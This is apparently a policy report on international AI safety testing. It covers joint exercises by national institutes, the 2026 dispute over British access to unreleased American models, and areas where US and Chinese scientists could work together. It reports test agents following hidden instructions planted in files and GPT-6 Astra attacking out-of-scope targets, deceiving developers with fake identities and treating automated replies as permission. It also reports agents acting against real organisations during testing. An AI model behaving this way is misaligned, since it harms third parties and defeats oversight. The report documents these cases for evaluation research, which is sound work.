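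The automated judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer did not.

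Human reviewers also had difficulties, because the right answer sometimes depended on where they were. Canada's team assessed the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A prompt about infringing the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test because the copyright had expired under Canadian law. A request that is harmful in one member country can be legal in another, so a common test also needs common definitions of harm.

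Britain ran a separate strand on hacking, with 40 multi-step tasks and more than 130,000 prompts from a French benchmark. This time the members agreed on the prompts in advance. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the results quicker to review than in the pilot.

### Testing agents

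The Network published its third and largest exercise at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists 70 contributors. Singapore's strand tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction in a file telling the agent to send the user's money to a stranger.

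Both agents did badly, with one behaving acceptably in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. An agent was also counted as failing if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it, so these figures overstate the danger. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in technical failure.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Both agents scored better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team read the records and found that the agents often tried to follow the instructions but could not operate the translated tools. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

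The two automated judges were less reliable at assessing agents than chatbots. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Britain led the hacking strand, which used two sets of puzzles in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The choice of puzzles affected success rates more than anything else the testers varied. The two agents solved about 68% and 57% of the easier set, but only about 11% and 8% of the harder one. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce made almost no difference.

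Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced the success of one agent, Model E, but barely affected the other, Model F. This may not have been a real difference between the models, because the testers had left other settings in place on Model F that limited how random its output could become. The closing summary in the report by Seah and colleagues swaps the two models by mistake.

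Errors in the test setup caused some of the failures. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and both agents failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such errors in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on the easier set and 13% of Model E's. A more capable agent could probably have worked around many of them, but the scores may still understate what these two agents could do.

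Results also varied from one attempt to the next. For 45 of the 79 easier puzzles, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The testers found that five attempts per puzzle removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove. Singapore's strand reported a single run for each model and language, so the differences it found between languages are less certain.

### From joint tests to written guidance

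The Network does not seem to have published a fourth exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a November study of who controls AI testing, found none after July 2025. Two members have continued on a smaller scale. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its South Korean counterpart tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, without an attacker, because agents in the July exercise had difficulty avoiding such leaks.

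The Network met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed its first document on good practice. The document is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and find errors in a test, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

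The guidance builds on a NIST publication, so American work still shapes the Network's methods. Members have also published their own advice. France's institute recommends that evaluators who are short of time first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test, except for details that would help an attacker or let developers train on the questions.

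Members plan to write about agents next, and realism may be the hardest problem. In the July 2025 exercise, Singapore's strand used simulated tools so that an agent could not harm anyone outside the test. Some agents noticed that the tools were simulated. One applied for a US Social Security number under an identity it had invented, and remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. More realistic tools would make agents less likely to notice the simulation, but a test environment with a real route to the outside world can be dangerous, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

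### Who controls the tests

Members have not shared the work equally. Adan and colleagues examined every institute's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented role in running a model in any of the exercises.

Kenya's contribution grew. In the language exercise, its staff reviewed and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the agent exercise, they also wrote ten fraud tasks, some involving the mobile-money service M-Pesa. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap", which more resources on the same terms would not close. They want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work.

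The documents don't show that anyone shut Kenya out, since they don't record whether its institute wanted to run the models. Canada, a rich country, had a similar role. Letting one team run everything also makes scientific sense, because the pilot showed how easily separate set-ups produce false differences. But nobody can catch an error in the shared set-up unless a second institute repeats the test. Australia and Japan repeated parts of the language exercise, which seems a sensible compromise.

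### Budgets and staff

The institutes' budgets are hard to compare because the available figures cover different years. A commentary from November 2026 puts the US institute, CAISI, at about $15 million a year and the British one, AISI, at nearly $90 million. The American figure is plausible, given that the US institute had $10 million in 2024. The British figure is harder to check because the £100 million that Britain announced in 2023 was initial funding for a taskforce, not an annual budget. Canada's institute has CA$50 million over five years, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, which is roughly US$7 million a year.

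If these figures are about right, the United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends far less on its public testing centre than Britain does. CAISI's budget probably understates American capacity, though, since other departments have their own experts on weapons and hacking. Staff numbers can also understate capacity, because a count of an institute's own employees leaves out researchers from other bodies. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) notes that Australia drew on researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, for the language exercise.

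At the Network's launch came an announcement that three governments, two philanthropic organisations and an industry-backed fund had promised a total of more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes. The American share of $3.8 million was to go through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration has since dismantled. The $11 million was not a budget for the Network, whose joint tests depend on the staff and computing power that each member chooses to contribute.

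### What the Network can and cannot do

The Network's mandate is weak, since it rests on a mission statement among institutes and gives the Network no legal power over its members or companies. This informality has had one advantage, in that the United States could skip an exercise without leaving the Network, and the other members could continue without its consent.

Access to models is a bigger limitation. The pilot and the language exercise used models that anyone can download. At least one model in the agent exercise was closed, but the published reports describe no joint test of a model before its release. Institutes negotiate pre-release access separately, and a government can interrupt it. This happened in 2026, when Britain's AISI temporarily lost access to new American models, which its membership of the Network gave it no right to see.

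The clearest use of the joint tests so far has been to improve the design of later ones. After the pilot, members agreed on prompts in advance. After the language exercise, they added a second automated judge. They also kept the judges' verdicts off the main sheet that human reviewers filled in, so that the verdicts would be less likely to influence them, though reviewers could still look them up. Laws or releases that changed because of a joint test are much harder to identify, and the Network did not design the tests to bring about such changes. In its summary of the language exercise, the Network warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a system was safe or fit for release.

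The common testing framework promised in the Paris Call could give this work a more direct use. The institutes already have a guidance document and a record of what goes wrong when they test together, but they would still need developers' permission to apply those methods to new models.

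## The 2026 dispute over British access to unreleased American models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had reviewed them. By mid-October the White House had reportedly dropped the request, and a British minister said AISI was testing the latest models. AISI is the best funded of the national institutes and belongs to a close American ally, so scientists in other countries probably can't expect better treatment.

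### Testing by consent

By early 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. That April, it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year, the two institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release, according to AISI's publications list. The companies took part voluntarily.

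This work made AISI useful to other governments. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, then said many countries wanted to learn from AISI (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

The White House's September request was narrower than its June ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's newest models, because the request concerned only testing before release.

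### From Mythos 5.1 to the October reversal

By 9 September Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without giving it to AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier AI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to the model. He added that AISI still saw some of the most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

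Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September, two days after Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump in New York. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the day after it was published.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never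 confirmed a wider loss of access.

| | On the record | From unnamed officials or press reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5.1** | Anthropic said only certain US organisations had it, and de Zoete confirmed that AISI did not | Anthropic appeared to be complying with the White House's request |
| **The request** | Neither the White House nor the companies commented | A senior US official and another person described it to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report |
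| **The reversal** | Narayan said Britain had worked with the US government and the companies "to retain access" | The *Telegraph* said Washington had withdrawn the request |

Narayan's announcement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence came in December, when OpenAI said that AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It remains unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

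The length of the interruption is also uncertain. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts it at 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. But AISI already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so for that model the interruption lasted more than a month.

Nobody has explained publicly why Washington changed its position. The *Telegraph* credited lobbying by Narayan, while Narayan credited King Charles III's recent meeting with AI executives, NDTV Profit reported. Reuters saw signs of a wider softening because Trump's new AI task force had said, two days before the *Telegraph* report, that developers must report security incidents.

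### What testers can learn before release

Released models often refuse requests to attack a network, and a user cannot tell from the refusal whether the model lacks the skill or a filter has blocked the request. Developers can give AISI a version without the filters, so that it can test what the model could do if the safeguards failed. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI had deep, non-public access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5, including access to variants trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. The firm also reports that AISI and CAISI found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that Anthropic then changed the design of those safeguards.

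AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September, illustrate the value of this access. AISI gave the model a simulated security exercise, with the filters against hacking switched off, and checked whether it kept to the permitted targets. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

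The records of the runs also show that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets outside that list.

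OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so a customer testing the released product might never have seen it. The depth of AISI's access therefore matters at least as much as its date. The results have limits, though. Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, and AISI said only that similar behaviour was "possible" outside one. AISI also designed the test using earlier incidents, and acknowledged that how to find entirely new kinds of failure is still unsolved.

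The findings came out after Astra's release, and nothing public shows that they delayed or changed it. For a later test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

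The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, AISI shared the results with Burnham before he spoke on 30 November about keeping control of AI. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

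Without early access, AISI could still study open-weight models without anyone's permission. In 2026 it found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If AISI had to rely on open-weight models, it could test comparable abilities without filters only after that delay, when criminals could download the same models.

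### The case for an American review first

Press reports differed on the American reason. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, said the administration wanted to ensure that the models were secure before companies shared them with partners. Politico, according to Mint, said officials wanted to make sure that "US systems" were secure. The first version suggests a concern that a model might escape or reach unauthorized people while a partner is testing it, and the second that it might help a partner find vulnerabilities in American networks before American agencies have fixed them.

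Both worries are reasonable for a model like Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the model built an attack on a web browser that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain it, and ran commands on the host computer. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system by combining several of the system's flaws. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking and needed safeguards during development as well as before deployment. A tester who receives such a model without filters has something more dangerous than the product customers will buy.

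A serious accident had also occurred at AISI. Its *Incident Report* says agents in a routine hacking test took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI points out that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which AISI itself lists as a possible cause. On 1 October, AISI described improvements to its security but said work remained.

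But the accident does not show that models are safer under American control, since OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures that summer. Reviewing a model in Washington first would not make a British test site more secure. If officials were worried about containment, they could have set conditions for AISI's tests.

The worry about American networks is a better argument for going first, because agencies need time to repair what a model exposes. But it justifies a head start of a known length, and no report of the request mentions a deadline. The administration had declined to publish its AI security framework despite requests from organisations on the left and right, so outsiders could not tell what a review involved or how long it might take.

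The senior official quoted by Politico gave another reason for reviewing the models first: "Because they're American companies". This is a claim to priority based on the companies' nationality, which better security in Britain would not address.

### Two permissions

AISI needs the agreement of both the developer and the US government to get access to unreleased American models. It is a directorate of a government department and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain, has no legal power to compel companies to share models. The US government could interrupt access without a formal ban, because a company whose releases it had restricted in June had good reason to comply with a request in September.

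The 2024 agreement between the two institutes covered sharing access to models, but it did not prevent the dispute. Distrust between their scientists does not seem to have caused it. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI had jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. On the day Narayan confirmed access, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still named the American centre as a partner, under its new title of Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. But the request had come from another part of the US government, and good relations between the institutes could not settle it.

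Narayan acknowledged this weakness when asked how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Firmer bases for access

Britain could try to put its access on a stronger footing in several ways. Mythos 5.1 is a useful test of each.

| Basis | Who would owe AISI access | Would it have secured Mythos 5.1? |
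|---|---|---|
| **Memorandum between governments** | The US government, as a political promise | Only if Washington had kept the promise |
| **Treaty** | The US government, under international law | Probably, if it covered unreleased models and US law made companies comply |
| **British statute** | Companies doing business in Britain | Doubtful, since Anthropic offered the model only in the United States |
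| **Secure site and cleared staff** | Nobody | Perhaps, if containment was the main worry |

A memorandum is the quickest kind of agreement to arrange. Britain and Australia signed one in May 2026 that covers sharing information on AI capabilities, joint research and possible staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. An agreement with Washington would need to go further, for example by giving American agencies two weeks alone with a new model, after which the developer would be free to share it with AISI. Either government could still break such a promise, but a missed deadline would be obvious.

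A treaty would be harder to abandon but much harder to obtain. Britain and the United States have shared nuclear-weapons information under a treaty since 1958, so close cooperation on dangerous technology is possible. But private companies own the models, unlike nuclear secrets, which governments control. A treaty would also need the consent of the government that made the September request.

Parliament could legislate without American consent. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic told another committee in October that governments must set the rules, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. But AISI says it is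 not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

A statute could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would give the government some leverage over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but less over a developer that keeps a model in the United States or whose own government tells it not to comply. The law would have to define access carefully. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means in practice. A company could meet a vague duty by providing the filtered product, and AISI might then learn less than it does now from companies that cooperate voluntarily.

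Secure sites would address the containment worry more directly. British staff with clearance from both governments could test models on machines without an internet connection, either in Britain or at an American site. AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024, so it would not have to bring every model to Britain. Isolation makes tests less realistic, but the Astra tests produced useful results without touching live systems. A secure site would not give AISI a right of access to any model, so it would work best alongside a memorandum that sets a fixed period for American review.

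Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest that AISI rely less on early access. They want it to support British testing companies and to lead research on verification and on tracing what AI agents do. AISI's testing software, Inspect, already has users in several national institutes, including in the United States. This work would keep AISI useful during another interruption, but British officials would still need to run an unreleased model to learn what it can do.

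## What American and Chinese scientists can study together

Leading American and Chinese scientists have largely agreed since 2023 on which dangers of AI are the worst and what research might reduce them. In September 2026 their governments promised to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Joint tests of unreleased models are not feasible for now, since even Britain's institute needed Washington's consent that autumn. But rivals have shared safety research on dangerous technology before, and scientists can study much without showing each other their countries' best systems.

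### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings at which scientists, most of them from China, North America and Europe, discuss extreme risks and agree on a joint statement. Diplomats call such talks "track II" because the participants don't speak for their governments. Yoshua Bengio convened the first meeting together with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. It took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit.

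| Dialogue | Main demands |
|---|---|
| **Ditchley Park, October 2023** | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| **Beijing, March 2024** | A ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| **Venice, September 2024** | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees for advanced systems, and more money for research on safety and verification |
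| **Shanghai, July 2025** | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that others can verify, and systems that are safe by design |

The scientists' demands became more practical over time. In Beijing they listed what nobody should build. In Shanghai they also asked for an international body to coordinate standards and check that developers respected the limits. They supported the request with examples of AI systems that had undermined their makers' attempts to control them.

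The Chinese participants have had closer links to industry than the Western ones. The signatories in Beijing included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Over the first three dialogues, the only signatory listed under a leading American developer was Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice. American companies build most frontier models, so their near absence weakens the statements.

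The scientists have also had better access to officials in China than in the United States. After the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, they presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and company executives. They have not announced a comparable meeting with senior officials in Washington.

### The Singapore research agendas

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, is more useful to researchers than a list of red lines. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China, contributed to it after a conference in Singapore that April.

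"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" divides the field into three areas. Research on assessment covers how to measure the likelihood and severity of harm, including tests for dangerous abilities. Research on development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it to that specification and check the result. Research on control covers how to monitor a system once people are using it, and how to intervene if it misbehaves.

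Neither this agenda nor its 2026 successor obliges a government or laboratory to work on anything. Both also include subjects that rivals could hardly study together. For example, research on assessment includes measuring how well a model can attack a computer network, and few governments would let a rival's scientists join that work.

### What governments did with the scientists' agreement

Governments have not adopted the scientists' red lines. The ban proposed in Beijing would have covered systems that help people carry out cyberattacks. Thirty months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at its "critical" level for hacking, and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse.

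Governments have come closer to the scientists' position on two other subjects. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is consistent with the aims of the dialogues, although the scientists' main demands concerned other dangers.

The second case is the incident channel of September 2026, which resembles the emergency agreements the scientists proposed in Venice two years earlier. But the channel came after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and those incidents probably did more than the proposal to persuade governments. The scientists may have helped by giving officials a ready-made idea, though this is hard to show.

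### Why rivals sometimes help each other

Cooperation on dangerous technology has precedents from the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues write that this was possible because both sides gained from preventing an accidental war, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

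They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which allows member states to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The aircraft carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so each side knows in advance how much the other will see. Rivals have also shared costs and expertise on projects such as the International Space Station.

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In 2017, China overtook the United Kingdom as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, but most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

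Existing rules are of limited help to scientists who want to collaborate more. Universities typically ask them to check a partner's identity, military links and presence on sanctions lists, and to consult lists of controlled goods. These checks don't show whether a particular study of AI safety could help a rival, a gap that Bucknall and colleagues try to fill.

### Four risks and four areas of research

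They name four risks:

- **Advancing dangerous capabilities generally.** Safety research can make AI more powerful as a side effect. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes models better behaved and also more useful.
- **Helping a rival in particular.** The weaker side may learn more from a joint project than the stronger one and so catch up.
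- **Exposing sensitive information.** Scientists who study how AI could attack a country's infrastructure may need to know how that infrastructure works.
- **Giving openings for hostile acts.** A partner could misuse shared computers or hide a backdoor, a secret way into a system, in jointly written software.

They then rate four areas of research against each risk.

| | Advances capabilities generally | Helps a rival | Exposes information | Gives openings for hostile acts |
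|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a rule for when a developer should stop training a model. They are the best subject for joint work because the experts who write them mostly organize what they all already know. That work could start from the voluntary safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in 2024 and the safety frameworks that Western developers have published.

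Verification is almost as suitable for joint study, because it is meant to confirm a claim rather than discover something new. Confirming a company's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset is different from finding out what data it used. The two sides can agree beforehand on what they will check, as the parties to the Open Skies Treaty did with sensors.

Some risk remains, because an inspector counting a data centre's chips may also notice how its security works, and a state that helps design a checking device could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

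Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software, scores worse because people can use it for many purposes. A computing cluster that can train a safer model can also train a more dangerous one. But sharing it gives each side a better chance of noticing what the other is doing. Software for running tests carries less risk than the computers.

Evaluations vary the most in how safely scientists can share them. Experts can compare tests for biased or false answers without revealing secrets, but tests of whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon draw on knowledge that governments guard closely.

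Bucknall and colleagues rate no area worse than "moderate" on any risk, and they do not advise against cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations. Their ratings are expert judgements unsupported by measurements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation. Work on an agreed vocabulary is very safe but does not by itself make any model safer, while a joint test of a dangerous ability might reveal something both governments urgently need to know.

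All 22 authors listed Western affiliations, so the ratings may also miss some Chinese concerns. Beijing might worry more than the authors do about foreign experts learning how advanced China's chip industry is. Two authors work at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, so they have a stake in finding subjects that suit the dialogues.

The ratings for protocols may be slightly generous. Governments and companies often use international standards to advance their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues mention that Chinese bodies have promoted telecommunications standards that favour Chinese companies and then enforced them on foreign companies in China. They consider such misuse the exception, but they also warn that politics can lower the scientific quality of an agreed text.

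### A shared incident form and a joint hacking test

The American and Chinese governments could ask scientists to write a common form for reporting AI incidents. The form would record what the system did, whether it accessed outside computers, whether it is still running and whom to call.

The form does not advance the frontier, because it contains no technique for making a model more capable. It gives neither country much help in catching up, since both already know how their own systems fail. The blank form reveals no secrets, but a full description of an incident might. If an agent escaped through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the description would show the other side how to exploit that flaw. The scientists could solve this by asking only for the effects of an incident at first, and for the method once a fix is available.

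Sabotage would be difficult because neither side has access to the other's computers. A government could still argue for a definition that covers its rival's typical accidents and leaves out its own, or send a false alarm. These are ordinary diplomatic problems, and a form that both sides helped write should make them easier to spot.

Suppose the same scientists want to test how well a model can break into the control systems of an electricity grid. To find the limit of its abilities, they have to look for the prompts and tools that make it perform best. Developers can reuse those prompts and tools. For example, researchers discovered that models solve many problems better when told to think step by step, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

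The team with the weaker model would gain most from these tricks. It would also acquire a test that its own country's developers could train against. A realistic test needs a detailed copy of a real grid, including its weak points, which no government wants a rival to study. The testers would probably need a version of the model without its filters, which would give a hostile participant a chance to misuse the model or tamper with the test software.

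The grid test deserves a worse rating than evaluations as a whole because it combines nearly everything that makes some evaluations sensitive. Careful design would not help much, because removing the realistic grid and the unfiltered model would make the test safer to share, but researchers could no longer use it to answer the question.

American and Chinese scientists could study the reliability of tests together. They could look for software errors like those that skewed the national institutes' arithmetic scores in 2024, using only harmless tasks and models that anyone can download. They could also work on ways to detect whether a model saw a test's answers during training. Neither project requires permission to use a closed model.

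### From the first talks to the September agreement

American and Chinese leaders began discussing AI at summits in 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss it. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, while DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

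Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of incidents that threaten national security. Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public, according to the headline of Roytburg's (2026) *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

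China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it within their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within the trade talks, since the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva.

The governments published the results of Xi's visit to Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Both say that the two countries will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in or by November and set up a channel for incidents. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said that the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

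The more serious gap is the unclear meaning of "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of event would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered whether a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel.

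### Bessent's plan to compare testing practices

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also said that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

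Evaluation was the part of the government talks closest to scientists' work, and its risk depends on how much detail the two sides exchange. Comparing checklists, such as how to choose a benchmark or record a model's answers, counts as work on protocols, the safest of the four areas. The risk is greater if American experts explain how they bring out a model's full hacking skills, because those methods are what make evaluations sensitive.

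A useful exchange could start with published material. The network of national institutes, to which China does not belong, finished guidance for outside evaluators in 2026. Chinese experts could comment on it and add their own methods without anyone revealing secrets. This would also give Chinese developers more reason to accept the network's methods.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The two governments gave overlapping but different accounts of what they had agreed on AI.

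| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Form** | A written account of the meeting | Remarks by Trump and Bessent; no written account had appeared when the first reports came out |
| **Safety** | More coordination to manage AI's risks and keep it under human control | "Joint guardrails", with no details |
| **Military AI** | No written agreement | Humans should always take part in military decisions |
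| **Chips** | Not mentioned in the account of the meeting | Trump wants to sell China only older chips |

The Chinese side also said that both countries had promised to cooperate more on AI, NDTV reported. Trump announced the guardrails in Washington the next day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the race. It found no information on what the guardrails would look like or when the two countries would negotiate them.

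Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two positions are compatible if he objects mainly to rules that many countries write together, because a deal between two presidents would leave him in charge of the American side.

The evidence for the military understanding rests on Bessent's account to the broadcaster CNBC. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The understanding appears broader than the 2024 agreement, which concerned nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole campaign in advance.

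### The chip restrictions of the same week

The United States tightened its export controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Developers train and run frontier models on specialised chips, and the most advanced ones come from American companies such as Nvidia. The US government restricts their sale to China because it fears they would strengthen China's armed forces and AI industry. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can obtain with a licence is the H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few.

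Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips may still be able to rent time on them in other countries. The measures announced on 16 November aim to stop Chinese companies from using these chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

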